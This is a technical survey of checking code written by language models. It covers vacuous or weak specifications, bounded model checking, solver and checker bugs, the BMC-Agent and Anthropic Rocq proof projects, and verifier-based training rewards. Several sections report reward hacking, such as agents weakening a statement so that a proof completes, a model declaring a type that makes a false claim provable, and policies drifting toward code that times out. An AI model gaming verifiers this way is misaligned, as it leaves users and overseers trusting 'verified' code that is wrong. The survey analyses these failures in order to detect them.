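Contradictions are harder to spot when they depend on particular values. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a method's specification (preconditions on its inputs and postconditions on its result) beside its code, and an SMT solver checks the code against it. A search function's postcondition requires the returned index to be strictly between two given positions. If a caller passes the positions 0 and 1, no such index exists. Because the function has no code yet, Dafny assumes the postcondition holds, and it then proves that an element of the list [42, 43] equals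 45.

Language models produce such contradictions too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that translated a deliberately false algebraic claim into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, although the right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable.

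Assumptions that don't contradict each other can still exclude the inputs that matter. In a device driver discussed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), an attacker can trigger an error with a negative number. Suppose a language model writes the harness, the small program that sets up the inputs and calls the code under test. The model might reasonably assume that the number lies between 0 and 16, as it does in normal use. The analyzer would then correctly report that the error cannot occur in the harness, but the driver would still be vulnerable.

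### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

The property `count8(a, n) <= n` holds for arrays of every length, but it also holds for a function that always returns 0. Even a full proof of it would reveal nothing about the 8-bit counter. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate hides three different questions, which they call surfaces:

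- **Surface A:** Does the verifier accept the program?
- **Surface B:** Does the accepted proof refer to the specification?
- **Surface C:** Does the specification express what the user wanted?

One of their examples is a method that should return the largest number in a list. The specification file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`, but none of the method's postconditions mention it, so Dafny accepts the method without checking the condition. This is a failure at Surface B. In another version, the postcondition mentions `MaxCorrect`, but the condition only requires a non-negative result. A method that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] then passes Surfaces A and B but fails Surface C.

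For Surface B they built a simple gate that takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. It accepts a method if at least one postcondition mentions something defined in the specification file. They applied it to a reproduction of a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler then translates into Python. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, and it wrote ten programs for each of 1,447 problems from three benchmarks:

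| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs that pass the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt, which came from the original system, may explain these figures, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the model or the rest of the system. The example in the prompt has no postcondition. It instead lists expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny still proved properties such as termination for the accepted programs, but for most of them it proved nothing about the result.

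The last row exaggerates the problem, because the gate also rejects useful postconditions written directly in the method, such as `r == 2*x`. The stronger finding is that around nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Many of these programs still appeared correct in testing, and 92.6 percent of all the HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. However, the evidence that their results were correct came from those tests, not the verifier.

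Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, in which several language-model agents write the specification, the code and the proof. VCG applies the gate to every component it delivers as verified. Emergence AI's description of the system, *VCG*, reports that about 27 percent of the components Dafny accepted in an earlier audit would have failed the gate. The company described the conditions proved for those components as trivially satisfiable. The later paper makes a more cautious claim, because a missing reference does not by itself make a condition trivial.

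Some fully verified programs still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 (11.5 percent) on one Rust benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) on another. A bad specification is one possible cause, but the translation to Rust or the tests themselves could also be wrong.

A more direct test of the specifications found a larger problem. Of the 1,316 programs in the second group that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41 percent) passed further checks on their preconditions and postconditions. These checks included running each postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs to see whether it distinguished them. A correct program can therefore have a specification that an incorrect program would also satisfy.

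### How to test for a vacuous pass

Hardware engineers knew of this problem long before it arose with language models. *LASA* (2025) gives the standard example, the property that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system in which no request ever occurs satisfies it vacuously. One test is to replace "grant" with "false", which never holds. If the property still passes, no request ever occurs, because any request would violate it. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), in 2001 Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect such cases, and commercial model checkers now routinely look for them.

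For a program, the simplest test is to replace the assertion with `assert(0)`. If the check still passes, no run reaches that line. This exposes both the contradictory assumptions about `n` and a silent cut that removes every run before the comparison. A bounded model checker gives a definite answer if its solver finishes, because the formula has a finite number of bits. Dafny's formulas can range over infinitely many values, and its solver may fail to find a contradiction that exists, so failing to prove "false" in Dafny is weaker evidence that the assumptions are consistent.

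*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that runs a similar test on mathematical proofs. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary new claim and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other. A formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted the test. Two of its assumptions were incompatible, even though its translation back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful.

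A script can also count the conditions the checker examined and how many were reachable, and reject a pass if either count is zero. These tests need only one run to reach the assertion, so they don't show whether the important runs do. Kani's `cover` statement can check for a particular kind of run by searching for one that satisfies a given condition. In the counting example, a search for a run with `count_ref(a, n) == 256` would find none with arrays of up to 16 bytes, which would warn the user that the pass did not cover 256 zeros.

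An example from Kani (2023) shows how `cover` statements can expose a faulty harness. The harness is meant to check that in every slice of an array, the last number is at least the sum of the numbers before it. The array [5, 8, 20, 57, 70] breaks this rule, because 20 + 57 is more than 70, but the check passes because an off-by-one error in the harness prevents any slice from including the last element. A `cover` statement for a slice as long as the array reveals the mistake. The first attempt to fix it excludes the empty slice, which another `cover` statement detects.

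Someone has to think of the condition to search for. Kani's *Cover statement* explains that an unsatisfied condition does not change the overall verdict by default, so a training script that reads only the verdict would miss the warning.

Tomb and Joshi automate part of this work. Their tool labels the assumptions, assertions and assignments, and the solver reports which labels the proof used. If the proof doesn't use the assertion it is supposed to establish, the assumptions contradict each other. If it doesn't use a line of the program, the specification may not constrain that line. For example, if a binary search is checked only for array bounds, its return values could change without affecting the proof. On four collections of Dafny code, the extra analysis changed the median time per query by between −4 and 6 percent, but it raised total time by 20 to 73 percent because some hard queries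 became much slower. It also found a contradiction in Dafny's built-in background axioms, which the developers then fixed.

Mutation changes the program to test whether the check then fails. If `a[i] == 0` in `count8` becomes `a[i] != 0`, the property `count8(a, n) <= n` still passes, so it does not depend on which bytes the function counts, but the comparison with `count_ref` fails on an array of one byte. A mutant that still passes does not always reveal a weak specification, since changing `i < n` to `i != n` leaves this loop's behaviour the same. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) applies mutation to hardware, injecting faults into a design to test whether assertions written by a language model detect them.

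In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) check that a mutant is not harmless by finding an input on which it and the original return different results. One method in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only a non-negative number, so a mutant that always returns 0 also passes. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

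They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for each valid input, and weak if it allows several results for at least one valid input. To show that a specification is strong, their tool builds a program that calls the method twice on the same input, and Dafny has to prove that the results agree. Dafny uses only the method's specification in this proof, so it cannot rely on both calls running the same code.

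Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85 percent) had weak specifications, including many that the benchmarks had labelled strong. But a weak specification isn't always a mistake. For example, a method that returns the position of any zero byte in an array may have several correct answers.

Even carefully verified software can have a specification too weak to rule out a serious fault. Silva and colleagues describe a test of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. Its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, although the code ensured this. To show the gap, researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the altered system still passed verification.

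### When the model differs from the machine

Suppose a program uses `sprintf`, the C routine that formats text, to write the result of `count8` into a three-character buffer. A count of 100 needs four characters, including the zero byte at the end, so the program writes past the end of the buffer. If the checker treats `sprintf` as having no effect on memory, the program passes even when the bound is large enough to reach that count.

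This gap has hidden real defects. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) reports an experiment with CBMC on 89 known memory defects in embedded software. Checking functions individually exposed 66 of them, and raising the bounds exposed another eight. Two of the remaining defects involved unsafe uses of `sprintf`, which CBMC did not support. For most of the others, CBMC ran out of memory and so did not report a pass.

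A model of the processor can be wrong too. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof of correctness, but Silva and colleagues note that its model of PowerPC processors did not limit the width of a constant stored inside an instruction. Real instructions have a fixed number of bits for the constant, so the proof allowed instructions whose constants did not fit.

The risk grows when a language model writes the formal model itself. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which Claude had to model how Etcd, a distributed database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude produced essentially the general description from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored near 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real system.

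CBMC and KLEE avoid this problem by translating programs according to fixed rules. Developers who find an error in a rule can correct it for every program at once. They can also run the original program and an executable version of the model on the same random inputs and look for differences in the outputs.

Another option is to check the compiled program instead of its source code. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this removes the need to trust the compiler or a model of the programming language. The result still depends on models of the processor and the operating system.

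### Bugs in checkers and solvers

Alive2, which checks LLVM's code rewrites, can raise false alarms or miss real errors. False alarms are easy to investigate because someone can inspect the reported error, but a missed error produces only a pass. To look for missed errors, a tester needs pairs of functions known to behave differently, and LLVM supplies few of them because most of its rewrites are correct.

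In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* (2024), Regehr and Livinskii described two ways to obtain such pairs. One uses YARPGen, which generates random C and C++ functions free of undefined behaviour. They changed it to also make a slightly altered copy of each function, then ran both versions and kept the pairs that gave different results. Alive2 should reject all of these pairs.

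The other way uses Minotaur, an optimizer that tries a huge number of faster replacements for pieces of a program and relies on Alive2 to reject the wrong ones. If Alive2 accepted a wrong replacement, the compiled program could misbehave. Regehr and his colleagues routinely compile large open-source programs with Minotaur and run their test suites, so they have a decent chance of noticing such misbehavior.

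Neither method found much, which is encouraging for the kinds of code tested. But Regehr suspects that missed alarms may remain in Alive2's support for function attributes, which are extra information that programmers or compilers attach to functions. Neither method tests these attributes thoroughly.

SMT solvers have a worse record. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports a year of testing Z3 and CVC4 on existing formulas with one operator swapped for another. The developers confirmed 819 bugs, including 489 in the solvers' default modes. The testing found 184 soundness bugs, where a solver gives a wrong answer, including 27 in CVC4.

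A checker may pass a faulty program if its solver wrongly reports that a formula has no solution. If the solver wrongly reports a solution, the checker instead produces a false counterexample, which a programmer can expose by running the program on it.

Later campaigns have continued to find bugs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) used a language model to write formula generators and compared the answers of different solvers. They found 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, CVC4's successor. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a bug, quickly fixed by the developers, in which Z3 wrongly reported a solution to a formula combining integers with a cosine. Few program checks involve cosines, and this bug would have caused a false alarm rather than a false pass.

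The checkers built on these solvers have bugs of their own. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) compared the answers of six mature tools on tens of thousands of programs and found problems in four of them. In *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, there were four tasks on which three tools reported that a property held while a fourth reported violations.

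Equivalence checkers can fail in the same way. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes tests of commercial tools that compare hardware designs with C-like code. The testers generated complicated designs that they knew were equivalent to trivial ones. When a tool wrongly reported a difference, its counterexample often contained the incorrect value it had computed. The testers could then ask the tool to prove that the design produced that value, and sometimes the tool proved this false claim. The vendors have since fixed these bugs.

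Donaldson nevertheless doubts that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. Testers find them with deliberately unusual inputs, and ordinary programs may rarely trigger them. That is less reassuring when programs are selected because a checker accepted them, since this favours wrong programs that pass by triggering a bug.

### Proof logs, witnesses and second checkers

A SAT solver can write a log of its reasoning when it reports that a formula has no solution. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or b) and not b" has no solution because the first two parts imply b, whether a is true or false, and this contradicts the last part. A separate program can check each step in the log without repeating the solver's search. Logs may contain millions of steps, but the rules for checking them are simple, and researchers have proved some small checkers correct. Some SMT solvers, including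 cvc5, can also produce proofs.

If a bug leads the solver to a wrong conclusion, its log should fail the check, and the user can treat the verdict as unknown. But the log covers only the formula, so if the bounded model checker left out a line of the program when it built the formula, the log can be valid while the program is wrong. Ruling out such errors requires a proof that the translation from program to formula is correct. Researchers have completed such a proof for a subset of Dafny.

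A witness is evidence that a checker supplies so that a second tool can validate its verdict. It can contain the inputs that lead to the error after a fail, or facts that every loop iteration preserves after a pass. For `count_ref`, the useful fact is that the counter equals the number of zeros seen so far. The second tool only has to verify that this fact is true and implies the property, not discover it.

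Since the second tool reads the original program, it can detect errors in the first tool's translation as well as in its solver. But a purely bounded pass may not produce a fact for the second tool to check, in which case the second tool has to repeat much of the search. The two tools also need a common witness format, and in the automotive study, CBMC's witnesses did not follow the specified one.

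Running two checkers independently covers the same parts of the process without needing a witness. If each wrongly passed one faulty program in a thousand and their mistakes were unrelated, both would pass only one in a million. But many tools share components. Kani uses CBMC, ESBMC is derived from the same code base, and several other tools rely on Z3. A bug in a shared component can produce the same wrong answer twice. Two tools can also be built on the same mistaken assumption about the machine. Requiring both to pass also means that a timeout in either one leaves a correct program without an accepted verdict.

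None of these methods checks the specification. The property `count8(a, n) <= n` could pass with a valid proof log, a validated witness and the agreement of two checkers, even though the function would still return 0 for an array of 256 zeros. Donaldson therefore recommends reviewing specifications carefully and testing them, including on random inputs, before letting AI write both the specification and the proof.

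## Bounded checks applied to code written by language models

Code written by a language model has often passed some tests before anyone runs a checker on it. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) measured how much of such code a bounded check could verify. Language-model agents tried to vectorize 149 loops from a standard compiler test suite, which means rewriting each loop so that one instruction processes several array elements at once. For 125 loops, they produced a version that matched the original in checksum tests. Alive2 then checked these versions against the originals, with loops unrolled up to a bound. It verified 57, or 46 percent of the versions that had passed the tests and 38 percent of all the loops.

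Some of the other 68 versions may be correct, because Alive2 can also run out of time or encounter code it doesn't support. The 57 verified versions could still fail on runs beyond the bound. The models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the rates are probably out of date.

The paper names two common sources of trouble, loop-carried dependencies and unsafe hoisting. A loop has a carried dependency if one pass needs a result from an earlier pass:

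```c
for (unsigned i = 1; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = a[i-1] + b[i];
```

If both arrays contain only ones, this loop turns `a` into 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. A version that naively handles eight elements at once reads the old values of `a` and produces 1, 2, 2, 2. Almost any test exposes this error. Hoisting moves an operation earlier in the program, which is unsafe if, for example, a division ends up before the `if` that protects it from a zero divisor. Random 32-bit inputs will rarely contain the zero that exposes this mistake, but a solver can find it easily.

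Vectorization can also put a fault beyond the bound that a checker can reach. A fast version of `count_ref` might read 32 bytes at a time and keep 32 one-byte counters, one for each position in the block, which it adds up at the end. Each counter wraps after 256 zeros, so the shortest array that gives a wrong answer is 8,192 bytes long. To find the fault, a bounded check would have to unroll the original loop 8,192 times, 32 times as many as for `count8`.

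### Agents that write the contracts

In the vectorization experiment, the original loop served as the specification. Most learned code has no trusted original to compare it with, and an operating system or a compiler is too large to check as a single formula. The BMC-Agent system of Sun and colleagues addresses both problems with contracts for individual functions. Agents based on Claude write the contracts, and CBMC, ESBMC or Kani checks each function against its contract.

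BMC-Agent starts with the functions at the bottom of the call chain. An agent reads each function's body and some of the places where the program calls it, then drafts its contract. From the body alone, the agent could mistake a bug for intended behaviour. Another agent selects the checks, the loop bound and the time limit. It also decides which called functions the checker should analyse in full and which it should replace with a stub, a stand-in that returns any value its contract allows. Ordinary code, with no language model, then builds the harness.

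A counterexample at this stage may only mean that a contract allowed something that never happens in the program. BMC-Agent therefore tests each one before reporting it:

1. It replaces the stubs with the real functions, fixes the inputs to the values in the counterexample, and runs the checker again.
2. It works upwards through the callers, using the checker to find out whether each caller can supply the values that the next call needs.
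3. An agent writes a program that starts from the highest caller. BMC-Agent compiles and runs it, and counts a crash only if it occurs during or after the call to the suspect function.
4. An agent judges whether the failure could occur on the real system or depends on something like an impossible hardware state.

The replay in step 3 is needed partly because step 2 examines each call separately. Each call in a chain may be possible by itself even if no single run can make them all. But the replay runs on the analyst's computer rather than the target hardware, so it may fail to reproduce a real bug.

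### A guard on tightened contracts

When a counterexample turns out to be unrealistic, an agent proposes a stricter contract that excludes it. This step could easily hide real bugs, since any counterexample disappears if the contract forbids its input. Suppose the contract requires `count8` to return the correct count, and CBMC finds a counterexample, an array of 256 zeros. Adding the precondition `n <= 255` makes the check pass. The precondition is justified if every caller already passes at most 255 bytes, but it hides a real fault if one caller passes a 4,096-byte buffer.

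Sun and colleagues define when such a change is admissible. The new condition must exclude the rejected counterexample, still allow some input, and remove no other counterexample unless validation has rejected that one too. It must also hold at every observed call. BMC-Agent checks this last requirement by asserting the condition at each of those calls, so the solver should refute `n <= 255` for the caller with the 4,096-byte buffer. When an agent tightens a stub instead, the solver checks that the real function never returns a value that the new condition forbids.

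They prove that an admissible change keeps every counterexample that the observed callers and the real called functions can produce. The working guard is an approximation that doesn't enforce the rule about other counterexamples, because the checker never lists them all. The proof doesn't need that rule, however. A greater weakness is that the "observed" callers are only those in the available source code, not other programs that use a public library.

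The guard does have work to do. In a run on 600 functions with 611 rounds of refinement, it rejected 95 proposed changes.

### What BMC-Agent found

Those 600 functions came from VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines of C that its developer wrote with substantial help from a language model. The checker produced 3,670 records of counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups and reduced to 43 reports. Sun and colleagues read the source code and confirmed 21 of the reports as bugs, in 13 functions. One function, which prepares program files for execution, could write past the end of the memory it was filling. Another used the length field of a network packet without checking it.

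The run took 14.1 hours, or about 85 seconds per function, and cost roughly $90 in model calls, or 15 cents per function. The cost is extrapolated because BMC-Agent recorded usage for only 43 percent of the calls.

FM-Agent, an earlier system that checks contracts with a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, produced 120 reports on the same code, of which 20 were real bugs. BMC-Agent's reports were more reliable, with 49 percent confirmed against FM-Agent's 17 percent. But the two systems agreed on only four functions, and FM-Agent found bugs in 16 functions where BMC-Agent confirmed none. Six of these functions violated their contracts with their callers, for example by reporting that a sound had played when part of it had failed. The automatic safety checks don't cover such violations. The other ten had arithmetic or memory faults, which a bounded checker is designed to find.

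The agents' judgement contributed a great deal to the result. On 47 functions containing 11 of the confirmed bugs, the full system found all 11. It found two when a fixed configuration replaced the one an agent chose, and one when the final audit, which also guides contract repair, was removed.

Sun and colleagues also tried BMC-Agent on 29 Linux driver tasks from SV-COMP, each with a reachable error. With CBMC as its checker, BMC-Agent reached 18 of the errors, while CBMC alone reached 10 and CPAchecker 13. Because no task was error-free, these results measure only how well the tools find bugs. The agents made no difference on 27 tasks from an Amazon library, most of which CBMC could already handle. Both CBMC and BMC-Agent found all seven bugs and verified 18 of the 20 correct programs.

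The most independent evidence comes from Linux developers, who by 23 November 2026 had merged 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues had proposed. Most of the 14 correct how the code handles failures. For example, one driver switched off its clock even after failing to suspend the device. In eleven other projects, Sun and colleagues confirmed 68 defects by reading the source. Seven of these were in Claude's C Compiler, about 50,000 lines of Rust written mainly by a language model. The other ten projects are mostly established software, so the totals don't measure how often learned code is wrong.

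### What "verified clean" covers

BMC-Agent labels a function "verified clean" if the checker examined at least one condition and found no violation. The label applies to the checks and bound that the configuration agent chose, and to the inputs that the contract allows. For `count8`, the agent could select a check for lossy type conversions, which fails when the counter's new value, 256, doesn't fit into 8 bits. If the agent left out this check and the contract didn't mention the count, `count8` would be labeled "verified clean" at every bound.

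A program made of clean functions is itself clean only if each call satisfies the precondition of the function it calls, each function behind a stub keeps its contract, and the stub reproduces everything the real function changes, such as a global variable. The ten arithmetic and memory faults that only FM-Agent found show that BMC-Agent can miss bugs of the kinds it checks for. They don't measure how often a clean label is wrong, since some of the faulty functions may have had inconclusive verdicts or counterexamples that validation rejected.

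The experiments used CBMC 5.95.1, which inserts unwinding assertions only on request, so a clean verdict may rest on a silent cut.

Sun and colleagues claim only "verification results within explicit bounds", and they regard clean verdicts on heavily tested libraries such as OpenSSL as positive evidence. That is reasonable because years of testing have already removed many faults from such libraries, but a clean verdict on newly written code gives less reason for confidence beyond the bound.

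### Choosing among several programs

Without a specification, a user can still have a model write several programs for the same problem and compare them. Correct programs all give the same results, while wrong ones can fail in many ways, so a program from the largest group that agrees is a sensible choice. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) use CrossHair to form such groups of Python programs in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*.

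The method first discards every program that fails the examples in the problem statement. CrossHair then compares each remaining program with the program that started each existing group, beginning with the largest group. If it finds an input on which the two differ, it tries the next group, and a program that matches no group starts a new one. If CrossHair finds no difference within its 15-second time limit, the program joins the group, so an unknown verdict counts as agreement. The final answer is the program that started the largest group.

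In one problem, the program has to find the largest product it can form from a list of up to 13 numbers. All ten of the model's programs passed the published examples. CrossHair found that for the list [0, 0, −1], one program returned 0, the right answer, and another returned 1. It sorted the ten programs into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct. When a problem states limits on its inputs, as this one does, the method gives them to the solver as assumptions, so CrossHair does not separate two programs over an input that cannot occur.

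With ten programs per problem and seven models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, the method raised average accuracy from 75.4 to 82.6 percent on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks. On 438 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, it raised accuracy from 56.5 to 64.7 percent. A perfect selector, which picks a correct program whenever one of the ten is correct, would have reached 87.3 and 70.4 percent. The method achieved about 60 percent of the possible gain on each set.

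Without the filter based on published examples, accuracy falls by about four points on each set, to slightly below that of SRank, a method that compares programs by running them on tests written by a model. The symbolic comparison takes little compute. On a desktop processor, it took an average of 21 minutes per model on HumanEval+ and 43 minutes on LiveCodeBench.

The largest group can be wrong because a model often misreads a problem the same way several times. CrossHair can also miss a difference and put a wrong program into a group of correct ones, where it may become the representative. Cho and colleagues found one or the other of these failures in 505 (5.6 percent) of the 8,969 cases with at least two correct candidate programs. This figure leaves out problems with fewer than two correct programs, where the largest group is far more likely to be wrong.

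Suppose someone applied the method to C and a model wrote ten programs for the counting example, six with an 8-bit counter and four with a wide one. With a bound below 256, all ten end up in one group and the method returns whichever program came first, which has a 40 percent chance of being correct. With a bound of 256, the checker separates the two versions and the method always returns a program from the larger group, which is faulty, so the more thorough check makes the result worse in this case.

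A system can also abstain instead of returning a program. Cho and colleagues describe deciding when to abstain as the main purpose of Sharma and David's 2025 method, which uses symbolic analysis of a model's programs. If ten programs split into groups of four, three and three, a selector still returns one from the group of four, whereas a system that abstains could treat the split as a sign of uncertainty. It would return fewer wrong programs, but it would also withhold some correct ones. Abstention doesn't help when the model repeats the same mistake across programs. With a bound below 256, the ten counting programs agree completely, so the system would not abstain.

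### Full proofs of compiled code

The main argument for using bounded checks on most software used to be that a full proof took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing, which runs programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass these inputs to its functions. The project turned the expected outcome of these tests into a property to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the program must exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.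 Claude wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, whose kernel checked every step and accepted them. The kernel would accept a faulty proof only if the kernel itself had a bug.

The 64-megabyte limit is also a bound, but to cover it, a bounded checker would have to unroll a loop over the input up to about 64 million times. A proof can instead use a statement that stays true after every pass through the loop. The proof still covers only what the test checks. If the test called `count8` without comparing the result with `count_ref`, Claude could prove that the function never crashes, but the count could still be wrong.

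The project took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because the proof kernel checks them. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. For the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, it proved not only the absence of crashes but also that the code follows its published standard.

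The proofs assume a single-threaded, statically linked program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never reach, or bugs that arise from threads, libraries loaded at run time or faulty hardware. EconoTimes reports that some targets remain unproved and that Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions differ from those of RISC-V. A proof about the RISC-V version of a library doesn't automatically apply to the x86 version, even if both come from the same source code. A week after Anthropic's post, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 program running under Linux, including the C library built into it. Experts guided the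 models.

Full proofs are also becoming an option for the compiler rewrites that Alive2 checks. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) notes that a proof assistant can handle loops of any length and integers of any width, but that writing the proofs has required a lot of expert labour. The paper uses language models to automate that work.

### When a bounded check is still the better choice

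A bounded check is a good first step for code that is probably wrong. It can return a failing input that anyone can run, whereas a failed proof attempt may not show whether the program is wrong or the proof is just hard to find. Sun and colleagues chose bounded model checking partly because it produces concrete counterexamples. Working on a proof can also expose errors, as the bugs Claude found in the OSS-Fuzz libraries show, but a developer who expects errors doesn't need to start with a proof, which is harder.

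Bounded checks also suit code that changes often. A proof about compiled instructions may need repair after any change to the source or the compiler's settings. A model can attempt the repair, but rerunning a bounded check on the affected functions takes little preparation. BMC-Agent's checks cost 15 cents per function and Anthropic's project took a few weeks, but it is unclear which approach takes fewer resources, because the two covered different properties of different programs.

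If the inputs are always small, a bounded check can give a full proof, as it did for messages of at most 255 bytes. The contest problem above allows at most 13 numbers, each between −9 and 9, which makes about 4.4 × 10^16 possible lists. A checker that finishes with those bounds has covered every list. CrossHair's 15-second comparisons don't guarantee this because they may run out of time first.

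When long inputs matter, as in a file parser that attackers can reach, a full proof is much more valuable than a bounded check that passes on short files. The two methods also work well in sequence, with a bounded check to find faults like the one in `count8` and then a proof of the corrected program. Few of the programs a model writes during training justify a proof, because most are checked once and then discarded.

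## Using the checker's verdict as a training reward

A solver can replace hand-written tests as the source of the reward in two ways. Developers can run a checker on every program the policy writes and turn each verdict into a reward. Or they can run symbolic execution beforehand on a trusted solution, save the inputs it finds as tests, and reward programs that pass them.

Direct checking keeps the guarantee, since every program that earns the full reward has passed on all inputs within the bound. But it needs a solver run for each program, and some runs end without an answer. With generated tests, the slow work happens once per task and every program gets a definite result, though only on the chosen inputs. In the counting task, a direct check that finishes with a bound of 256 rejects `count8`. Tests derived from `count_ref` reject it only if symbolic execution followed a path with at least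 256 zeros.

### What to pay for an unknown verdict

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one prompt. The checker passes three, finds counterexamples for two, and runs out of time on the other three. Because GRPO scores are relative to the group, the reward for an unknown verdict changes all of them:

| Reward for an unknown verdict | Passed | Unknown | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
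| 0.5 | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Program left out of the group | +0.82 | no update | −1.22 |

Giving zero reward to every program the checker can't verify discourages programs that are hard to check as strongly as those with a known fault. Over many updates, the policy shifts towards short code with few branches, even on tasks where longer code would be better. That bias does little harm if users will discard unverified code anyway. For example, a compiler that keeps the original instructions whenever a check fails gains nothing from a correct rewrite it can't verify.

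Partial credit for timeouts causes a problem when no program passes, even though it looks fairer. If five programs fail and three time out, those three are the best in the group and score +1.29. The update then makes programs that time out more likely, whether or not they are correct.

Leaving out programs with an unknown verdict avoids both effects, but the policy then gets no direct correction on code that the checker can't handle, so it can keep writing programs that are both wrong and complicated. The groups also shrink, and if seven of the eight programs in a group time out, the remaining one has nothing to be compared with.

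Training systems tend to treat a timeout as a failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues do this in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where they train models to write Dafny programs together with their proofs. Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), also uses Dafny. It gives a reward of 1 to a verified program and 0.1 to one that compiles and keeps its specification but doesn't verify, so a timeout earns the same 0.1 as a failed proof.

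### How long the solver may run

Tan's first training run called the verifier about 200,000 times. At SV-COMP's limit of 15 minutes per call, this could have taken up to 50,000 hours of processor time. Ma and colleagues stop Dafny after 30 seconds and Nagini, a Python verifier, after 90.

With limits this short, verification need not slow training down. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters on Dafny tasks, and each training step took about an hour on 32 graphics processors. Updating the model took just over half the time and generating text about a third. Most verifier calls ran while the model was still writing other programs, so lowering the time limit did not shorten the step. Ma and colleagues also store each result in case the model submits the same program again, and they keep Nagini running between calls, which made each call roughly ten times faster.

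In a bounded check, the formula grows with the bound, so a short time limit also restricts how large the bound can be. If comparisons on arrays of 256 bytes time out, developers can either keep that bound and give correct programs no reward, or lower it and give `count8` the full reward. Setting a separate bound for each loop lets some checks finish that would time out with one large bound for every loop.

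### Partial credit for programs that fail

One way to give feedback when every program in a group fails is to add points for resembling a known solution. Masud and colleagues describe PPO-Coder, which compares the syntax tree and data flow of the generated program with those of a reference. But similarity is a poor guide to correctness. `count8` differs from `count_ref` only in the type of its counter, so it would score close to the maximum. Another system in their survey, Posterior-GRPO, adds points for good reasoning only when the program runs correctly, so these points can't make up for a wrong program.

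Ma and colleagues instead take the partial credit from the verifier. Dafny breaks a proof into separate obligations, such as one for each postcondition or array access, and reports which ones it could not prove. Their reward sorts these into five categories and gives credit for the share proved:

```
r_c   = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
score = (sum of w_c · r_c) / (sum of w_c)
```

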